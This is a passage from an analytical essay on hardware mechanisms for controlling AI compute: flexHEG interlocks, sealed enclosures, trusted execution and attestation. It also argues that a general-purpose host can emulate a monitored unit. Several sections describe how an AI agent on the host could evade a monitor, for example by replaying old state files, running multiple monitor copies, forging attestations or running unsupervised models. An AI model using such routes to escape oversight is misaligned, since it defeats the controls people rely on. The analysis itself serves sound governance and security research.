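The argument is convincing for questions about which chips exchange data and how much, but weaker for questions about what a chip does with the data. Once an accelerator has a program and its inputs, it can work for some time without sending anything across the boundary. To find out which operations it performed, the guarantee processor needs information from inside the accelerator, so it must read the accelerator's memory, trust its internal counters or recompute some of its results. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wrote in their interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that if nobody can trust what the accelerator reports, the guarantee processor can still rely on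 the traffic routed through it and on its own clock.

### Where the interlock could go

Petrie and Aarne name four possible places for the interlock: on the accelerator's die (the piece of silicon itself), on a small chip beside the die, in the accelerator's memory, or in a separate component that relays network traffic. An interlock closer to the arithmetic circuits can monitor more but has to handle more data.

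NVIDIA's H100, for example, exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory. NVLink, the direct connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes a second, and PCIe, the general-purpose bus that leads to the wider network, carries 128.

| Place | What it could observe | Traffic to handle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the die | Internal state, and any link the designer routes through it | Up to about 3 TB/s if it covers memory | Needs the manufacturer, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |
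| Beside the die | Links that the designer routes through it | 900 GB/s for NVLink, about 3 TB/s for memory | Very little space, and any delay slows the accelerator |
| In the memory | Model weights and intermediate values | About 3 TB/s | Today's memory has little or no programmable processing |
| At the network card | Traffic with other servers | Up to 128 GB/s | Does not see NVLink |

Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die helps security, because signals that never leave the die are very hard to tamper with. It may also be possible with existing hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, and one group of them can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. New software might turn these into guarantee processors, but only NVIDIA could sign it.

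The interim report preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily and manufacturers could use it with several kinds of accelerator. The report also identified a serious weakness. Anyone who intercepted accelerators in the supply chain before the guarantee processor was fitted would have unrestricted chips. To prevent this, designers could cryptographically pair each accelerator with one guarantee processor so that it works only with that processor, but this again requires changes to the accelerator.

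Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for a checking processor if a group doesn't have the manufacturer's help. Other companies can replace the card, as Amazon does with its Nitro cards. A modern card such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes a second and already has programmable processors and encryption circuits. The card's owner would still have to cooperate, because large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic.

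### What an interlock at the network card cannot see

The main gap in an interlock on the network cards is traffic inside the rack. In NVIDIA's NVL72, the network cards connect the rack to other racks, but its 72 Blackwell GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink, through nine separate switches. The main processors' instructions to the GPUs and each GPU's exchanges with its own memory also bypass the cards. The rack uses a different network to reach the internet and storage, and another for its management controllers. Each of these networks would need an interlock as well.

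If a rack has interlocks only at its network connections, the whole rack is a black box containing both the accelerators and the untrusted main processors. Its 72 GPUs have ample memory for a trillion-parameter model. Such a model could run in the rack and do any amount of additional calculation, and the interlocks would monitor only the data entering and leaving the rack.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model, so a treaty limiting training runs of that size could treat 72 GPUs as a single unit with little loss. Treating them that way would be nearly useless to an operator who wants one AI to send a particular kind of calculation through a monitored unit.

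A network card can also read the accelerators' memory by DMA, which would show some of what it otherwise misses. But these reads pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify them. Putting interlocks on NVLink too would be more reliable. Each accelerator's traffic there is about seven times as heavy as on PCIe.

Even an interlock right next to the accelerator leaves the host's main processors unchecked. If the engineering company in the earlier example ran a fluid simulation on the accelerator, the simulation would have to cross the interlock, and the guarantee processor would at least have a chance to examine it. But the company could run a small simulation on the main processors without crossing the interlock.

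### The cost of encrypting the traffic

Monitoring the traffic is of limited use if an attacker can alter it or copy it further along the cable, so the interlock should also encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much work this would take on an H100, assuming AES-256 in GCM mode, a standard method that keeps data secret and reveals any alteration.

AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds of roughly four operations each, which they rounded to 50 operations per byte. Checking for alterations adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second. If a link carries $B$ bytes a second, encrypting all of it takes this fraction of the chip's capacity:

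$$f = \frac{75\,B}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}.$$

| Link | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | $9.6 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | $6.75 \times 10^{13}$ | 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | $2.25 \times 10^{14}$ | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's calculation for PCIe mistakenly shows the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would again give 11 per cent. Their result of 0.5 per cent is still right, because the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second gives 0.48 per cent.

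These are order-of-magnitude figures for the power and circuit area that encryption might need, and dedicated circuits could be more efficient. They don't measure how much a working system would slow down. The delay could be very short, because in this mode the hardware can generate the scrambling pattern in advance and combine it with the data in one quick step as the data passes.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with strong high-level political support. The cost of encrypting PCIe is well within the lowest figure. Encrypting both NVLink and PCIe would add about 4 per cent, which would fit within the 5 per cent figure if the rest of the system were very cheap. Encrypting the memory traffic would need strong political support, but it would be unnecessary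 if the memory were inside the same sealed case as the chip.

A cheaper scheme would authenticate only some of the data. Sender and receiver share a secret random schedule that determines which blocks carry a genuine signature, and the other signatures are dummies. Suppose the receiver checks one block in $N$ on average. An attacker who alters $m$ blocks without knowing the schedule then escapes detection with probability of about

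$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^m.$$

If $N$ is 100, one altered block would go undetected 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that 500 altered blocks would all go undetected is less than 1 per cent. The scheme would catch large-scale deception but might miss a change to a single important number. Petrie and Aarne suggest always signing the most important blocks, and they warn that the uncertainty makes any guarantee much harder to reason about. The scheme also leaves the data readable.

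### How keys decide which accelerators can work together

Encryption also lets the guarantee processors decide which accelerators can share a job. Petrie and Aarne call their procedure encrypted cluster formation. Suppose accelerators A and B are supposed to work together, and accelerator C, on the same network, is not. For data going from A to B, the procedure works like this:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, and gives the identity number of each.
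2. A's guarantee processor reads the declaration and finds that it needs to send data to B.
3. It obtains B's public key. It can ask an outside authority, which returns the key with a signed approval and may set a limit on time or bandwidth. Alternatively, it can look the key up in a table of its own.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on A's output.
5. It encrypts the session key with B's public key and sends it to B.
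6. B's guarantee processor recovers the session key with its private key. It can also check that A has approval to send.
7. It loads the session key into the circuit on B's input, which can now decrypt everything A sends.

B does the same for data going the other way. If someone connects C to the cable, C receives A's data but cannot read it, because nobody has sent C the session key.

The host may control every cable and switch, but it does not have the keys. The signing unit in the payment example had the same advantage. An authority that approves connections could limit a cluster to, say, 1,000 accelerators without any guarantee processor having to recognise what they were computing. In the terms used earlier, the interlock controls a resource here, and it does that well.

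Keys can restrict a finished model in a similar way. If the weights leave an interlock only in encrypted form, and only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt them, the model can run only on those devices. Petrie and colleagues mention this mainly as a protection against theft and misuse, but it would also prevent an AI from running a copy of itself on an ordinary server. This part of the proposal comes closest to forcing an AI's computations through a monitored unit, because it applies to the computation that produces the AI itself. It does not cover other programs that the AI might write and run elsewhere.

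The procedure has some weaknesses. Each device uses one session key for all its recipients, which is efficient when it sends the same data to many of them. But an attacker who breaks into recipient B's device gets sender A's key, and can read A's messages to everyone else or forge new ones. If A occasionally signed its messages with its private key, this would reveal the forgeries. Some network switches also speed up training by adding up numbers as they pass through. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so they would need their own guarantee processors.

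Any unencrypted path between two clusters would undermine the separation. NVLink is one such path if the interlocks are only on the network cards, and an owner might also add a hidden bridge. Some unencrypted traffic is unavoidable because users need to send questions and receive answers. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by training several modest networks separately, each within the limits, and using an ordinary program to send each question to the most suitable one. They expect such a system to perform worse than one large network and suggest setting the limits lower to allow for it, since a guarantee processor could not easily tell that its network was part of a larger system.

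### Sealing the accelerator

The check is secure only if nobody can reach the wires between the interlock and the accelerator, because anyone who could attach another wire there could bypass it. FlexHEG therefore puts the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor inside a *secure enclosure*.

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows if somebody has opened it. Seals, locks and round-the-clock cameras may be enough to provide this. Such an enclosure suits an agreement in which each side has to prove what its chips have done and inspectors can visit. Attackers can apparently defeat some of the seals used during the Cold War, but defeating thousands in one data centre unnoticed would be much harder.

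A promise about the future needs more protection, because a seal can reveal tampering but can't stop an owner who has decided to openly break an agreed limit on training runs. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure detects the attempt and acts before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor. Its walls contain a fine pattern of conducting wire whose electrical properties change if it is cut. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the power supply. A battery keeps the sensors running when the machine is unplugged.

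Erasing the secret keys in response to tampering protects confidential data and prevents the device from signing false statements. It does not stop an attacker from using the bare accelerator, so enforcing a limit also requires destroying the chip. Proposed methods include a voltage surge from charged capacitors, many microscopic one-way switches inside the chip, and a reactive powder that burns through it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

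Another method, which needs no battery, is to derive the device's secret key from the exact electrical properties of its walls, so that damaging the walls destroys the key. Engineers call this a *physically unclonable function*. But deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within about a millisecond. Whenever the device uses the key, the key also has to travel along internal wires, where a skilled attacker might read it.

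### Heat and repairs

Companies have protected small encryption processors with sealed enclosures for decades, but an accelerator produces far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. All of that heat has to pass through the enclosure wall if the cooler is outside, or air or liquid has to flow in and out if the cooler is inside.

The interim report includes a calculation for a copper wall between chip and cooler. If $P$ is the heat in watts, $L$ the thickness of the wall, $k$ the conductivity of copper and $A$ the area of the chip, the temperature difference across the wall is

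$$\Delta T = \frac{P L}{k A} = \frac{700 \times 0.02}{401 \times 0.00082} \approx 42\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

With a wall two centimetres thick, held at 20 °C on the outside, a 700-watt chip would reach about 62 °C, which is tolerable for a processor. But the calculation assumes that the cooler can keep the outside of the wall at 20 °C, and it does not allow for sensors that conduct heat less well than copper. Petrie and colleagues concluded that such a wall would have to be thin and highly conductive.

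If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, air could flow through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors inside could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs may be a bigger problem. A large enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than a small one around each chip, because it does not have to fit a particular accelerator, but someone has to open it when a part fails. While training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At that overall rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would be interrupted about every 26 days, though not every interruption requires a repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. This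 is fairly simple where all the GPUs connect through central switches, as in the NVL72, but harder in Google's systems, where accelerators form a grid and pass data through their neighbours.

### Whether an enclosure can stop a state

The strictest American certificate for devices of this kind is level 4 of the FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with that rating on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers did break an older IBM model.

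The 2025 reports call for a device that can withstand governments. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, although they could not estimate the cost per device. This is a major concession, because the proposal needs its strongest enclosures against states.

They respond that the protection only has to make the expense and risk of cheating outweigh the benefit. A state that wants to steal a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, so even an expensive attack is worthwhile. A state that wants to exceed a limit on training would have to open thousands, and each one would add to the expense and to the risk that inspectors, spies or whistleblowers find out. The argument is reasonable for secret cheating on a large scale, but it is much weaker if a state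 breaks its promises openly and can spend months working out a method to use on every chip it owns.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that mathematicians can help prove a processor's logic or software correct, but nobody has a comparable method for a physical barrier. A state that helped design the enclosure might leave a weakness that others could not find. Rival blocs could each build an enclosure and put one inside the other, so that an attacker would need to know the weaknesses of both. Aarne and Petrie think that duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the accelerator's cost.

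If the owner wants the check to work and only the AI is untrusted, the enclosure is easier to secure. The AI cannot physically open it, so it would need a human helper or a flaw it could reach through the permitted traffic. Seals and inspections might then be enough, and most of the risk would lie in the interlock and its software.

### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips without a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would drop out of advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work on adding one. Changing all the leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years, which they call a rough estimate. Old chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. Had manufacturers started when the report appeared in April 2025, the old chips would have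 dropped out between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

Adding the hardware to existing accelerators would be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to build a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock at the network card, and software that records and checks what the accelerators compute. Their estimates for the parts add up to between 50 and 90 person-years, or more if the team attempts the harder kinds of check. They thought deployment could follow within 2 to 4 years if the parts proved easy to combine with modern hardware.

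FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and their equipment might still be in use when the most powerful systems arrive. If work had started in April 2025, only the fastest version of the add-on project would have met that date. A project starting in October 2026 would reach deployment in late 2028 at the earliest, so the 2027 target is realistic only for a project that was already well advanced by late 2026.

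The documented prototypes are much more modest. The 2024 memo set the end of 2025 as the date for convincing demonstrations. The interim report mentions a proof of concept, then under way, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, including the AI processor. A data-centre GPU such as the H100 alone costs several times that. The team did not intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use in detail. It can help test whether a monitor can recognise different kinds of work, but it is not on the data path and cannot block anything.

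NVIDIA's Sentry is closer to the network-card version, because its card is on the data path and can block traffic. But Sentry protects the operator from the agent, so it does not have to meet flexHEG's hardest requirement, which is to keep working when the operator is trying to get around it.

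## The case for relying on trusted execution in existing chips

A monitor based on trusted execution could run on servers that companies can already buy, whereas Guillotine would need new processors and a full flexHEG device would need years of development. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell server hardware with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shut out even the machine's operating system. According to *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page about a 2025 attack on such hardware, these environments are meant to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs.

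The chips can also prove to a remote computer what software they have loaded. This makes them useful for controlling an AI, because the owner of a secret can withhold it until a machine proves that it is running an approved monitor. If the rules change, the owner can write and approve a new monitor without replacing any hardware.

### Measured start-up, attestation and key release

The proof begins when somebody switches the machine on. The first code to run is a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. Before it starts the next program, it computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if even one bit of the program had changed. It adds the fingerprint to a special register and then starts the program, which does the same for the one after it. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. It can only add to it, by the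 rule

$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the program about to start, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program cannot erase its own fingerprint, because the program before it recorded the fingerprint before handing over control.

Engineers call this *measured boot*. It records what the machine loads but does not stop anything from loading. In *secure boot*, each stage checks the next program for an approved signature and does not start it without one. When a host creates a protected virtual machine, the processor measures its initial contents in a similar way to measured boot.

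*Attestation* turns the measurement into evidence for somebody else. Suppose a company keeps a secret $K$ on a key server in another building and wants only its approved monitor to have it. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The host loads the monitor into a protected area, and the processor records its fingerprint $r$.
2. The monitor generates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives the public key $q$ to the processor.
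3. The key server sends a random number $n$ that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs all three values with a key that the host cannot read, producing $\mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{chip}}, (r, n, q))$.
5. The key server checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the chip and the number $n$. It compares $r$ with the fingerprint of the approved monitor.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts $K$ with $q$ and sends it. Only the monitor has the private key that can decrypt it.

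The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report, and the signature over $q$ prevents the host from substituting its own key. The host carries every message, so it can block the exchange, but it cannot learn $K$.

Step 5 may involve several organisations. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of trusted execution on accelerators by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes an endorser that vouches for the certificate, a provider that supplies the expected fingerprints and a verifier that compares them with the reported ones. When Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs attest together, Intel's service also passes on the evidence about the GPU, so everyone has to trust Intel fully. All these services are part of the trusted computing base.

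A matching fingerprint proves that the approved monitor started. If the monitor has a flaw, an AI might take it over later with a carefully written request, and the fingerprint would not change. Anderson's third requirement, that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, therefore applies here too.

### Protecting the monitor from the AI

Chip makers developed these features largely for customers who rent cloud servers and do not trust the companies that own them. The customer's workload runs in the protected area, which guards it against the owner's operating system and hypervisor. To control an AI, the hardware must instead protect the monitor from the workload, which is the AI. If the AI ran in the protected area with the monitor outside, the hardware would hide the AI's memory from the monitor.

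The solution is to run the monitor in the protected area and treat the AI as the dishonest cloud provider. This allows for an AI that controls all the ordinary software on the host, including the hypervisor, because TEE designers already assume an attacker with that much control. Airlock applies this principle by running the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another.

Protecting the monitor does not force the AI to use it, however. The monitor also needs to hold something that the AI cannot do without, such as the key to an outside service, to a set of data or to the model's own weights. How much control this provides depends on the key:

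- **A service.** The AI has to return to the monitor every time it wants to use the service.
- **Data.** Once the monitor has shown the AI a record, the AI can keep a copy, so the key controls only the first reading.
- **Weights.** The model cannot run without them. But they have to be in readable form while it runs, so the protected area must include the accelerators.

The engineering company's payment system belongs to the first group. Its monitored unit could be a protected virtual machine on the AI's own server instead of a separate chip. The company's key server would release the signing key $k$ only after the virtual machine attested that it was running the approved monitor. The AI would submit its payment orders through shared memory, and the bank would not have to change anything. An AI that took over the hypervisor could switch the monitor off, but it could not then sign payments.

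The daily limit is harder to enforce because the monitor has to remember how much it has approved that day. If it saves the total on the host's disk, the AI could restart the monitor and give it an earlier version of the file. Encrypting the file would not help, because the earlier version would be validly encrypted too. The AI could also start ten copies of the monitor, each of which would pass attestation and approve a full day's payments. The company could prevent this by giving the key to only one copy at a time and keeping the total on the key server, or it could ask the bank to enforce the limit. A signing chip with its own permanent memory would be less vulnerable to both attacks.

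The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the start-up Mithril Security have already built a working demonstration that uses trusted execution to protect a model's weights. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an AI "custodian" that leases a model to a "borrower". The borrower runs the model on its own machines but must not obtain the weights. The model runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, where software reports how much computation the borrower uses and includes an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

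The adversary in this demonstration is the borrower, but an AI agent on the host would be in a similar position. It could query the model only through the protected area, where a monitor could inspect the questions and answers. NVIDIA's Sentry controls the same path with a network card. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its demonstration was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of accelerators and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

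### Extending the protection to accelerators

A large model runs too slowly on main processors, so a useful protected area has to include accelerators. By default it does not, because the main processor prevents devices from accessing protected memory. The usual workaround is a *bounce buffer* in ordinary memory. The protected virtual machine encrypts its data and copies it to the buffer, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. This slows every transfer.

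Wang and colleagues examined 51 designs that do more than this, 41 of them published since 2022. They sorted the designs by where the controlling component is located.

| Class | Component in control | Designs | Whom the survey recommends it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-type | Trusted software or firmware on the main processor | 16 | Cloud companies that buy their accelerators |
| Accelerator-type | A controller in the accelerator, on its board or on the bus leading to it | 31 | Accelerator manufacturers |
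| Mixed | Components on both sides, working together | 4 | Companies that can design both sides |

Some of the accelerator-type designs closely resemble flexHEG's interlock. HETEE, published in 2020, puts a security controller on the PCIe connection between the host and its accelerators, a similar place to flexHEG's interlock. It works with processors and GPUs that have no protection of their own. HETEE protects users' data from the host, whereas flexHEG would restrict what the owner may compute.

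Three of the four mixed designs, from Arm, AMD and Intel, follow an industry standard called TDISP. Trusted software on the main processor and a security manager in the device set up an encrypted connection. The device becomes part of one protected virtual machine, which avoids the bounce buffer.

The survey also weakens the argument that the hardware is already available. Of the 44 accelerators that the researchers had used or simulated, 34 had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed a complete system, and only on particular products. Without attestation, a host could imitate an accelerator in software and read everything the protected virtual machine sent to the fake device.

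### ACAI: one virtual machine with sole use of a GPU

*ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, describes a host-type design for Arm processors. The design builds on an Arm feature that divides memory into separate "worlds" and keeps protected virtual machines in one of them. A table records which world each block of memory belongs to, and the hardware checks every access by a processor core or a device against the table.

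This is not enough when several protected virtual machines use devices, because the table cannot distinguish between two virtual machines in the same world. The IOMMU can, so ACAI takes control of it away from the hypervisor. The hypervisor can still request changes, but trusted firmware makes them and rejects any that would affect a protected device. ACAI also disables a performance feature that lets devices bypass the IOMMU's address translation.

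To attach a GPU to a protected virtual machine, ACAI goes through these steps:

1. The hypervisor moves the memory regions that control the GPU into the protected world, which ends its own access to them.
2. The trusted firmware checks that no other protected virtual machine has the GPU, and resets it.
3. The firmware sets new encryption keys for the connection between the processor and the GPU.
4. The GPU sends a signed report of its own firmware and settings.
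5. The processor's trusted software adds this report to the virtual machine's attestation, so that a distant verifier can check both together.

The keys come before the attestation report so that a GPU swapped in after attestation would not have them and could not communicate with the virtual machine.

Sridhara and colleagues designed ACAI to protect a cloud customer, but its rule of exclusive ownership would also suit a monitor. If the monitor's virtual machine owned the GPU, the AI on the host would have to send its GPU requests through the monitor, much as a model under Guillotine has to send requests through a hypervisor core.

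Compared with running everything unprotected, ACAI increased running time by an average of 43.5 per cent on a GPU and 12.1 per cent on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. The rest of the system slowed by 3.8 and 1.9 per cent. These are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board, because no processor with the necessary features was available. If the GPU figure held on real hardware, it would be more than twice the 20 per cent that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept with strong political support.

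### GuardAIn: an accelerator that does not trust its host

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built GuardAIn for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. It is an accelerator-type design and does not need a TEE on the main processor. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, assumes that the accelerator is trustworthy, that an attacker controls the whole host, and that the company supplying the model and the customer supplying the data do not trust each other.

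At start-up, the accelerator checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature. The model's supplier and the customer each agree a separate secret key with the accelerator, and they receive a signed statement of the firmware version during the exchange. They then send the model and the data through the host in encrypted form. When the host asks the accelerator to run the model, the following happens:

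1. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the working space.
2. It waits for confirmation that the host no longer has access.
3. It checks that the list of operations is the one the supplier intended.
4. It decrypts the model and the data and runs the operations.
5. It encrypts the result with the customer's key and erases the input.
6. It gives the host access to the encrypted result.

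The accelerator locks the host out before decrypting the model, because the host could otherwise copy it. Decryption begins only after the lock is confirmed, so if the host interrupts the locking, the model stays encrypted.

Step 3 prevents a less obvious attack. The host prepares the list of operations, so it could add one that copied the weights into the answer. Many earlier designs check each command separately and would miss a change in the order. GuardAIn checks the whole sequence with message authentication codes, which are short tags that only somebody with the right key can compute. For three programs $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, the model's supplier uses its key $K_M$ to compute

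$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M, B_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = \mathrm{MAC}(K_M,\; t_1 \,\|\, t_2 \,\|\, t_3).$$

If the host replaces a program or changes the order, $T$ no longer matches. The host also chooses where in memory to put each program, so the customer tags the list of addresses, along with $T$, using its own key. The accelerator recomputes the tags and stops if any differ.

GuardAIn's design comes close to making an accelerator run only approved computations, but it lets anyone supply the program. An AI that controlled the host could apparently agree on keys with the accelerator and submit its own program, which GuardAIn would protect in the same way. To restrict the accelerator to approved computations, the manufacturer would have to change the firmware so that it accepted only lists with the monitor's tag.

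GuardAIn adds very little overhead for large models. In most of the team's tests with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, it increased response time by less than 0.1 per cent. A model with only 125 million parameters took 16 per cent longer with an input of 50 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), but only 0.9 per cent longer with 2,000. As inputs get longer, the model's own calculations grow faster than the amount of text to encrypt, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the time. Loading the model takes noticeably longer because the accelerator has to lock its memory and decrypt the whole model, but this happens only once per session.

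GuardAIn can be so fast partly because it encrypts what enters and leaves the accelerator but not the accelerator's own memory. Wang and colleagues simulated a main processor and an accelerator that both encrypted their memory, but in blocks of different sizes. For models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, preparing the first token took 48 to 73 per cent longer and producing the rest took 40 to 45 per cent longer. Preventing people from reading the accelerator's memory with laboratory equipment may therefore make the system much slower, unless both chips use blocks of the same size or the memory is hard to reach.

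The larger problem is that GuardAIn works on only one accelerator. A single Ascend 910A cannot hold a 13-billion-parameter model with inputs much longer than 2,000 tokens, and the most capable models are far larger. Splitting a model across several accelerators would mean encrypting the data that they exchange. GuardAIn encrypts data on the accelerator's general-purpose cores, which reached at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, while the connection between two Ascend accelerators carries 60. Dhar and colleagues concluded that supporting several accelerators would require dedicated encryption circuits.

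### NVIDIA's protection across several GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 has such circuits, along with a built-in key for attestation and a controller that manages the protected mode. It works with protected virtual machines on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It does not encrypt its own memory, but according to the survey, the physical risk is minimal because the memory chips are stacked in the same package as the processor, where an attacker cannot easily attach a probe.

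When a model needs several GPUs, the connections between them need protection as much as the GPUs do. According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell generation can also protect data on NVLink, which connects the GPUs, and the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a whole rack of processors and GPUs. If this works as NVIDIA describes, a monitor could keep the weights of a very large model encrypted everywhere outside one protected rack. At least for anyone who trusts NVIDIA, that would address the gap flexHEG leaves when its interlocks are only at the network cards.

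NVIDIA will also require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking where advanced chips are, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track their chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. Both measures would track a chip's location without routing its computations through a monitor.

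### When the owner runs something else

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, who developed the flexHEG designs, object that attestation can show what software ran but cannot stop somebody from running other software. This is true of measured boot by definition. In ACAI, for example, the hypervisor cannot take a GPU away from a running protected virtual machine, but it can shut the virtual machine down and then use the GPU for anything else.

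Defenders of trusted execution can reply that the other software would be useless without the keys. An AI that shuts down the monitor and takes back the GPU would have no model weights to run, no access to the encrypted data and no way to sign a payment. Nobody has to detect the change of software, because the key server releases keys only to a machine that can attest that it is running the approved software.

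The strength of this reply depends on whether the host can find a substitute for what the keys protect. The host cannot substitute another payment key, because the bank accepts only that one. But an AI that cannot decrypt its own weights could download and run a freely available model, which might be less capable but would work without supervision. The fluid simulation needs no secret, so the host could run it on the GPU as soon as the monitor was gone.

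The objection is strongest against a limit on training. A state that trains a new model from scratch produces the weights itself, so nobody else can withhold them, and it may also have its own data. An inspector could ask for attestations from all the chips a state has declared, but the state would not provide one for a chip it had used for secret training. FlexHEG's interlock and secure enclosure are meant to deal with such an owner.

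### Forged attestations

Key release depends entirely on the attestation being genuine. If an attacker can forge one, the key server will give the secret to the wrong software, and the owner may never notice. Several research groups have recently found ways to forge attestations.

TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and could use them to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection as well. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. SC Media reported that Intel planned none either.

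A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that somebody with brief physical access and cheap equipment could interfere with protected virtual machines on both companies' servers and forge attestations on Intel's. Both companies acknowledged the findings but said that the attack was outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

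These answers are consistent with what the companies promise, but they mean the chips can't be the only safeguard against a state or company that owns the servers, because an owner has unlimited physical access. The engineering company is in a better position because it wants the monitor to work. It can lock the server room and release keys only to servers it knows. Its AI would need a human helper to carry out either attack.

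Attacks that need only software are more worrying in this case, because the AI is already on the host. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one that let a malicious host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge attestations (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack on the same AMD feature with similar results.

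An AI with ordinary access to a server probably could not have used Fabricked, which requires control of the firmware that starts the machine. An operator can make this firmware harder to change, as Amazon does with a separate chip on the main board. But the designs in this section are supposed to stay secure even if the AI controls all the host's software, and they would not have done so on the affected AMD servers.

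## The case that a general-purpose computer cannot be forced to use the unit

Sceptics argue that a host able to run any program can do the unit's calculation itself, and that no monitor can reliably recognise when it does. Manufacturers may eventually repair the flaws behind attacks such as Fabricked, but this argument would apply even to a server with no flaws. Sceptics can draw on results that computer scientists published between 1936 and 2000, none of them about AI. Each result holds only under specific conditions and is narrower than the argument built on it.

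### Universality and emulation

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each argued that any computable function can be broken down into simple mechanical steps, a claim known as the *Church-Turing thesis*. In modern terms, according to *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025), the fixed circuits in a processor are enough to compute anything computable. The thesis is not a theorem, because the everyday idea of "computable" has no formal definition. For a digital unit, the argument does not depend on the thesis, because a programmer can write an *emulator*, a program that imitates the unit.

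Engineers can build any digital circuit from memory cells and NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. An emulator could work like this:

1. It stores a list of the unit's gates and the connections between them.
2. It stores the current contents of the unit's memory cells.
3. It computes the output of each gate in turn, using ordinary logical instructions.
4. It updates the memory cells and starts again for the next clock cycle.

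The emulator produces the same bits as the unit, but it may be millions of times slower because it handles one gate after another, while the unit's gates all work at once. The host would rarely need to imitate individual gates, though, because it could run any program that computes the same function, such as one that applies the fluid formula from the earlier example.

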